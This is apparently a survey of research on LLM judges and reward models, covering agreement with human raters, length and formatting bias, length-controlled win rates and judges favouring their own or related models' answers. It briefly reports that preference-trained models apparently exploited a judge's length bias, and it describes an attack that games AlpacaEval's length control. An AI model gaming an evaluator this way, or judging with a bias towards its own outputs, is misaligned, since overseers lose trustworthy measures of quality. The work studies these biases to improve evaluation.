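Adding a second judge does not reliably catch the first judge's errors. Voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them and made the same error on the other, so comparing the two judges would not have revealed it. Luna reached a firm conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Keeping only the conclusions that Luna and Haiku shared removed most of Luna's errors, but left a result for just 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a researcher couldn't tell whether two judges that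 agreed were both right or had made the same error.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of familiar answers before using it. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, a correction can make old and new results comparable. If the ranking of the answers has changed, the researcher has to score the old answers again.

### When judges agree with one another

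Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share blind spots. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations between individual raters.

| Quality rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
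| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

If people and judges were measuring the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be the geometric mean of the correlation between two judges and the correlation between two people. For linguistic acceptability, that would be √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.36, well above the observed 0.21. The judges must therefore share something that the people don't. The gap is smaller for task quality, where raters can check the requirements, with an expected correlation of 0.50 and an observed one of 0.42.

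Averaging several judges improves their agreement with people, but only up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, one judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people, and the average of five judges had about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 of a third person.

These comparisons are fair only if judges and people are compared with the same reference. The average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's ratings, so it is easier to match. When the researchers compared the judges with the average of all three raters, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.42 to 0.52. That would have put the judges above the human level of 0.47, even though their scores had not changed.

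Han and Kim found a similar pattern in preferences. When three judges each named a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements with the voter had been independent. But each comparison had only one vote, and if that voter made an unusual choice, every good judge would disagree with it. The result therefore doesn't show how much bias the judges share.

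### What low agreement means when people disagree

Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can score. If 70% of readers prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other on every pair, two random readers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random reader 70% of the time, which is the highest possible score and exceeds the agreement between two readers.

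By the same reasoning, GPT-4's early result of 85% is close to the highest score a judge could get, at least on comparisons without ties. If two people agree on 81% of comparisons, that limit is between 81%, if the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs, and 89%, if it is spread evenly. Yang and colleagues found more room for improvement on PandaLM, a set of broad pairwise comparisons, where the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 and people had 0.92. On a set of technical answers, the best judge's kappa of 0.62 was above the human figure of 0.56.

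Pooling people's labels can hide how much they disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that this often makes judges seem to match or surpass people. When people are nearly unanimous, though, a judge's low agreement with them is a warning sign about the judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine people had an average correlation of 0.97, so their differences could explain very little of a judge's disagreement with them.

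A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which people provide the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups evidently valued different things in a summary, so the judge could not have agreed closely with both.

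## Do judges and reward models favour longer answers?

Some judges and reward models favour longer answers, but the result depends heavily on how researchers measure the preference. In a 2026 test with padded answers, two of five judges clearly favoured the longer version, another probably did, and the other two showed no clear preference. Several recent reward models instead score correct answers lower when they are wordy. Researchers can adjust win rates for length, but this may also remove credit for useful content.

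### Length and content

A longer answer is sometimes better. For example, an answer that explains why a cake sank is more useful if it also explains how to prevent it next time, which takes more words. A judge or reward model has a length bias if it prefers longer answers even when the extra words add nothing useful.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits a judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the paper measures by how hard the text is to predict. It argues that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass. But text can be hard to predict without being useful. For example, a tangent about the history of baking powder would increase the information mass of an answer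 about baking a cake.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a question about the capital of Australia. They measured how far each model's answers exceeded the shortest sufficient answer, and the median excess varied about tenfold across 76 models. They also describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee on arithmetic questions whose answers already appeared in the prompt. GPT-4, as the scorer, tended to prefer long answers even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

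### Three ways to measure the preference

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. It works on any existing set of comparisons, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. An unbiased judge will show a positive correlation if the longer answers in a dataset are usually better, and a judge biased towards length could show none if they are usually worse.

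A padding test checks more directly whether length itself affects a judge's choice. The researcher lengthens an answer without adding facts, then asks the judge to choose between the two versions. Since the content is nearly the same, a consistent preference for the longer one suggests length bias. But padding is artificial, and some of it may make an answer easier to follow.

Regression uses ordinary answers and predicts the verdict from several variables at once, including the length difference and which model wrote the answer. The estimated effect of length excludes whatever the other variables can explain.

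### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used regression to estimate what a policy's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the anchor's. With slightly simplified notation, their model gives the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = q + φ · tanh(Δ / σ) + ψ · γ

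Here q is the policy's general advantage over the anchor. Δ is the length of the policy's answer minus that of the anchor's, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. In the last term, γ is the prompt's difficulty for the anchor, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this policy.

The function tanh levels off as its input grows, so a second extra paragraph helps less than the first. Tanh is 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.76 when the policy's answer is one standard deviation longer, and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer.

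To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit the model to the judge's verdicts, set Δ to 0 so that the length term disappears, and average the remaining probabilities over all prompts:

length-controlled win rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(q + ψγ))

The result still behaves like a win rate. The anchor scores 50% against itself, and swapping the policy and the anchor turns a score of 40% into 60%. The researchers estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit each policy separately, so adding a new policy leaves the old scores unchanged.

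Suppose two policies are equally good, with q = −0.2 for both, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and prompt difficulty has no effect. Policy A's answers are as long as the anchor's, so z = −0.2 and its win rate is 45%. Policy B's answers are all one standard deviation longer, so z = −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41 and its win rate is 60%. Without the length term, both win rates are 45%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are three of the six models, with GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers as the anchor:

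| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Ordinary | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detailed rather than concise answers changed its ordinary win rate by 41 points and its length-controlled win rate by 10. For Mixtral, controlling for length almost eliminated the effect. Claude 2.1's detailed answers still scored 12 points higher than its concise ones after the adjustment, either because the extra detail was useful or because the adjustment was incomplete.

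Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in the comparison, the improvement was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

### What length control can remove by mistake

The main objection to length control is that it can remove credit for real quality. The regression estimates φ from prompts on which the policy wrote more or less than usual. If the policy's longer answers also contain more useful content, φ will include some of the benefit of that content. For example, training with a reward model might lead a policy to add a worked example to its explanations. Readers and the judge could both be right to prefer those answers, but the adjustment would treat part of the improvement as length bias.

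Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an attack. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers being short. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. The penalty hardly changed the scores of models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

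The adjusted figure is also hypothetical, since nobody knows what the policy would have written at the anchor's length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes a more direct method, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

A paper that compares reward models should therefore report the ordinary win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length. A lead that remains after the adjustment is hard to explain by length. If the lead disappears, the longer answers may have won because of padding or because of useful detail, and someone has to read them to find out.

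### Near-zero correlations and strong padding effects

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether judges still have a length bias. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between length difference and verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench. Every correlation was below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. They conclude that researchers who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts no longer need to give length bias much attention, though they warn that other prompts and tasks could give different results.

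*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used a padding test instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, one an expanded version of the other with no added facts. The shorter versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, to test whether judges would identify the longer version as more complete.

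Norman and colleagues tested all five of Soumik's judges, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Padding score (Soumik) | Prefers complete answer to cut one (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% |
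| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% |

The two judges with the highest correlations are the two that did not favour padded answers, so the measures don't rank the judges similarly. The prompt may explain part of the mismatch, since GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik told it to reason step by step before its verdict.

But the correlations are also suspiciously small. Longer answers are often better in ordinary chatbot comparisons. In the human preference data that Chang and colleagues used to test BLEU, people preferred the longer answer 65% of the time. A judge that agrees with people should therefore show a clear positive correlation even if it has no length bias. And even if the true correlation were zero, chance would typically produce values of about 0.02 in either direction over MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons. The 21 judges' verdicts overlap heavily, so their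 correlations aren't independent, but it is still odd that all of them are so close to zero.

One possible cause is a scoring error. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If their program reversed the verdict for the second order but not the length difference, the results from the two orders would cancel out and the correlation would be near zero for any judge. They plan to release their raw verdicts, which could show whether this happened. Soumik made a related mistake in an earlier analysis by assuming that the longer answer always came first, when it came second in 16 of the 50 pairs. The paper still lists a general preference for concise answers among its main claims, although the corrected scores contradict it.

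The padding test is the better evidence, but it has only 50 pairs, so the margin of error on each score is up to 0.28. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference.

### Reward models that penalize wordy answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five reward models. For each grade-school maths problem, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate a wrong answer and a correct one, then to rewrite the correct one at greater length. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

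They then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's hidden states for the verbose answers and for the concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents wordiness. The correction subtracts the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, if h = (3, 2) and p = (0.6, 0.8), then p · h = 3.4 and h′ = (0.96, −0.72). Since p · h′ = 0, the corrected state has no component along p. The reward model's head then scores h′ instead of h.

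The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
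| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old DeBERTa model did about as well as chance when the answers had similar lengths. It looked accurate on pairs with a verbose correct answer only because the correct answer was always longer. The four newer models scored 7 to 25 points lower when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Some verbose rewrites may contain new mistakes, which a reward model should penalize, but the correction recovered much of the loss for three of the four models. For Skywork Llama 8B, the improvement was too small to be reliable.

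Measuring correlation gives quite different results for the same reward models. On RewardBench 2, the four newer ones tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, some of which need long answers. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the relevant comparison for best-of-N, the average correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.13.

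A correction can work on one of these measures and fail on the other. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues estimates the effect of length across all prompts together. On average across the five reward models, it cut the size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the correlation among answers to the same prompt went from 0.10 to 0.12. Fein and colleagues' method reduced the same-prompt correlation to 0.04.

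The correction had a modest practical benefit. In a best-of-64 test on maths problems, it raised the reward models' average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval prompts, with length controlled for, the corrected version's choices beat the uncorrected version's for four of the five reward models. The exception was the AllenAI model, whose corrected version had a win rate of only 46.2%.

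### When the reward model and the judge share the preference

Length bias is most misleading when the reward model and the judge both have it. The reward model gives longer answers higher scores, so the policy learns to write more. The judge then prefers the longer answers, and the win rate rises even if the content is no better.

A preference for longer answers can reverse a comparison between two reward models. If policy A in the earlier example were slightly better than policy B, with q = 0 instead of −0.2, it would win 50% against the anchor, but policy B would still win 60% because its answers are longer. The researcher would then choose the reward model that produced policy B. After length control, policy A would have the higher win rate against the anchor, 50% to 45%.

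The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 fits this pattern. The biggest falls in win rate after length control were among open models that had gone through preference training. One of them, Snorkel's Mistral model, was trained and selected with PairRM, a small model that compares answers in pairs. The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,616 characters, against the anchor's 2,049, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. GPT-4's answers averaged 1,365 characters, and its win rate rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. Dubois and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

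Results from policy training also suggest that judges and reward models favour longer answers. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, rewarding length alone improved policies about as much as using a trained reward model did. The policy trained with the smallest reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* tended to write longer answers. In the PrefBERT experiment, GPT-4 rated the wordiest policy highest, although human readers rated it lowest.

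Penalizing length during training to correct a bias towards longer answers can cause a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran training four times at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy more confident in its wording and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels.

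Correcting one bias can shift the policy towards another, and a test on a fixed set of answers can't detect this because the shift appears only in the answers that the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish this shift from a successful correction. They examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart. They recommend testing each correction on at least two policies, with best-of-N or full training, and reporting changes in accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user.

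### Style control

Judges can also favour headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik gave the same five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings and lists. The judges saw each pair in both orders. On the same scale as the padding scores, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 (which did not favour padding), +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

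People may like formatting too, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. The two chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that formatting had little consistent effect on their choices. The judges' preference for markdown was generally strongest on maths, coding and factual questions, where lists and headings may help, and weakest on creative writing.

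Style control extends AlpacaEval's regression to formatting. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can include terms for other biases, such as the difference in the number of headings or list items. The researcher then sets these terms to zero along with the length term. Suppose length adds 0.3 to z, formatting adds 0.2, and the policy is otherwise equal to the anchor. The ordinary win rate is then 62%. Length control alone lowers it to 55%, and adding style control lowers it to 50%. The Arena-Hard scores in *Nemotron-Cascade* include an adjustment of this kind.

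Longer answers usually contain more headings and lists, so the regression may not separate the effects of length and formatting on preferences. It can still estimate their combined effect, which is enough to adjust a win rate. As with length alone, the adjustment may discount some real quality, since a table or a numbered list can make a technical answer easier to use.

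## Do judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing different judges on the same answers. Most studies that do this still find some bias towards a judge's own answers and those of related models. The size of the bias varies widely, and in some model families judges are biased against these answers. This bias can distort a comparison of reward models when one policy is more closely related to the judge than the other.

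### Two ways to measure the preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than other judges favour those same answers. It shows family preference when it does this for answers from other models in its family, for example when a large Qwen model judges a small one.

A judge's raw votes don't measure how much it favours its own answers or those of related models, because a model that wrote the best answers and judged perfectly would still vote for itself most of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality, from the scores a judge gives its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can do without gold judgments if they use a panel of judges from several model families and compare the right numbers.

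Their panel has four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplies both judges and answers, but no judge rates its own output. Every judge family compared every pair of answer families on 194 prompts in both orders, which makes 9,312 verdicts. With ties counted as half a win, P(j, c) is the average support that judge family j gives to the answers of family c:

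P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is how far the four judges' average support for family c is above or below one half, and γ_jc is how far judge j's support for that family is above or below the average.

The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three. Every comparison hands out one point, so a judge's four averages always add up to 2, and the other three families get (2 − P(f, f)) / 3 each on average. The difference is

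row-wise measure = P(f, f) − (2 − P(f, f)) / 3 = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

This mixes the judge's preference, γ_ff, with the general standing of its family's answers, b_f. The alternative is to keep the answers the same and change the judge:

column-wise measure = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges = 4/3 × γ_ff

All four judges' support for family f contains b_f, so it cancels out.

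Measured column-wise, against the other three judges' scores, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own answers equally. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other judges gave them 0.544 on average, a difference of 0.076. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other judges gave them 0.421 on average, also a difference of 0.076. The row-wise figures, 4/3 × 0.120 = 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because they don't account for the other judges also scoring Qwen's answers above 0.5 and Yi's below it.

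| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three | Row-wise, points | Column-wise, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |

All four families show a positive lift, averaging 6.7 points. The row-wise figures correlate at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, so they mostly measure quality.

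The factor 4/3 arises because a judge that gives its own family δ extra points takes an average of δ/3 from each of the other three. If all four judges do this, a family scores on average δ + δ/3 higher with its own judge than with the others. A lift of 7.6 points therefore corresponds to 5.7 extra points from the family's own judge.

### Could the related judge be right?

The column-wise measure doesn't show which judge is right. The lift would look the same if the Qwen judge's scores reflected a real merit in Qwen's answers that the other three judges' scores missed. Awuni and colleagues checked this with human labels from three researchers, who compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. One annotator was excluded under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs.

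On the 248 of those pairs that had usable verdicts from all four judges, a regression gave a same-family effect of 0.370 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% win rate to 59%. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed the effect only slightly, to 0.382, so the judges were not favouring related models' answers for a quality that these two people also saw. The check is fairly coarse, because the two people agreed on only two thirds of all the pairs and could easily have missed small differences.

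The evidence is stronger for the direction of the result than for its size. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the average lift from 6.7 points to 3.7. Across 72 combinations of tie rule, prompt source and judge size, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The judges also had a strong position bias, changing their pick on 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The analysis counts those pairs as ties, which hides any family preference in them.

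### Eight newer models on clinical questions

The Awuni panel consists of models from 2024. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical question-answering service. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were presented in random order without model names.

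Their main measure, also column-wise, is the average rank the seven other judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the judge that wrote it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The first two columns of figures below follow from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Difference | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
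|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is a poor guide to bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest. Qwen3.5-122B usually ranked itself near the bottom, yet still higher than the others ranked it. The difference in ranks is also limited, because nothing can rank above first. For Opus it was 0.97 and could not have gone much beyond 1.0. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose difference had a higher maximum.

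GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competition, but its rubric scores for them were 0.75 points lower than the other judges' scores, on a scale from 0 to 5. A strict judge can score every answer low and still favour its own, so raw scores need an adjustment for strictness. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) made this adjustment for image captions by rescaling each judge's scores to a common average and spread, then doing the same for the scores each caption writer received. All 12 of their models favoured their own captions, and models in some families, such as LLaVA, also favoured captions from related models.

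Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers. The two judges in a family ranked its answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes the judge that wrote each answer, so it can't separate the two kinds of preference. But if the other judge in each family had been neutral, the average would have been roughly half as large, about 0.6. If the average weights both judges equally, the published figures imply that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families did, and those of the other model in their family about 1.2 positions higher.

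The preference was just as strong (1.26 positions) when the judges ranked 100 of the questions without any scoring criteria. It was weaker in 200 simulated consultations with patients (0.53 to 0.62 positions). Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher.

### Do judges recognize their own text?

An early explanation was that models favour their own answers because they recognize them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied news summaries and found that models better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly, as summarized in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This is a correlation, and a third factor, such as a distinctive style, could produce both the recognition and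 the preference.

Ansari and colleagues told judges who wrote each answer on 200 questions, and the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. It should have risen if judges acted on knowing who wrote an answer, so hiding names does almost nothing to reduce the preference.

Chae and colleagues got a different result when they told judges that something was their own work. Instead of writing answers, ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Two gave nearly everything the same score. The other eight rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher than those of other models, after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. But the average rating was about 4.9 when the prompt called a selection "your own" and 4.5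 when it attributed the selection to another language model. This difference was the same whether the label was true or false.

The two experiments used different labels, which may explain the conflict, since a model may not treat its exact version name as referring to itself. The judge in a normal policy comparison sees no label, so labels can't cause self-preference there. The unlabelled result also suggests that wording matters, because the judges showed no preference for their own selections even though each model's selections were distinctive. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

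### Familiar text and shared mistakes

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposes that a judge could favour its own style without recognizing it as its own, because the text is easy for it to predict. The usual measure of this predictability is the average log-probability the judge assigns per token, which shows how likely it would have been to write the same words.

Awuni and colleagues recorded this figure for the first 400 characters of every answer. It averaged −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical token probabilities of e^−0.69 = 50% and e^−1.38 = 25%. When they added the difference in predictability between the two answers to their regression, the same-family effect fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a reduction of 61%.

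The 61% figure does not establish how much of the preference familiarity causes. Models in a family share training data and methods, which could separately make each model's answers easier for the others to predict and more likely to be rated highly by them. Predictable text may also be better, for instance because it is clear. Adding any variable that helps predict the outcome of a logistic regression can also change the other coefficients, even if that variable is unrelated to the others in the model. A proper test would vary how predictable answers are to a judge while keeping their quality the same. Awuni and colleagues propose this experiment but didn't run it.

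Judges may also favour models that function similarly to themselves, as Goel, Struber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which Awuni and colleagues cite. Shared mistakes could be one cause. A judge that wrongly treats a medicine as safe in pregnancy will mark down a correct warning and accept an answer that repeats its own error, whichever model wrote it. Related models probably share more such errors, so a judge could appear to favour related models even if style played no part.

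In Awuni and colleagues' data, an embedding-based measure of overall similarity in style and meaning didn't predict the judges' support. The measure doesn't isolate details such as lists or hedging phrases, which might still influence the judges.

### When the judge really is better, or just unsure

On questions with checkable answers, models that prefer their own answers are often correct to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual knowledge and code. Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8. On mathematics pairs with exactly one right answer, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct.

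The same model picked its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other was right. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. If its answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs, it might pick its own answer in 94 of those and in 4 of the other 5. Then 94 of the 98 times it picks its own answer, it is correct, even though it also picks its own answer in most of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

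A judge that picks its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. It may be unable to tell which answer is right, and might have chosen the same wrong answer from any model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by rerunning four earlier studies with a control. Wherever a judge's own answer was worse than the opponent's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the opponent's, and ran the comparison again. They counted self-preference only to the extent that the judge chose its own answers more often than the replacements.

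Roughly half of the results lost statistical significance with this control. The Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval prompts show how much the control can change the results. In that comparison, a majority vote of three other models determined which answer was worse.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Support for its own worse answer | Extra support compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
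| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

With the control, only the larger judges favour their own answers. The smallest judges look the most biased in the uncontrolled figures, but they were close to guessing. The control may still overstate the larger judges' bias, because it replaces their losing answers with others that also lost, without matching them on quality. A 32-billion-parameter model's losing answers may be better than their replacements.

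### Studies that find no preference or a reversed one

The test closest to a reward-model comparison found mixed results. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used reward models to train small Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 policies to comment on stories. Larger models from the same three families then judged the trained and untrained versions. Compared with the other two judges, the Gemma judge gave its own family's answers a win rate 3.8 points higher, the Llama judge 2.6 points higher and the Qwen judge 2.8 points lower. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 7.6 points for Qwen 2.5, so family preference must also depend on the task, the training or the other judges. The differences in the story test are small and reported without margins of error, so some could be noise.

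Mukherjee and colleagues found no preference for answers from a judge's own model family in their data on health questions in Indian languages. After an adjustment for human ratings, judges rated these answers within 0.035 standard deviations of what the other judges' ratings predicted. Only two of the three models that wrote the answers also served as judges, so the test covers few families.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured their rivals' and three did neither. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated the models' answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers kept pairs whose average ratings differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then judged its own answers against these near-equals, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its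 own answer in both orders on 74% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 19%. For comparison, each model also judged pairs written by two other models, where LongCat-Flash-Chat chose an answer designated in advance 43% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 42% of the time.

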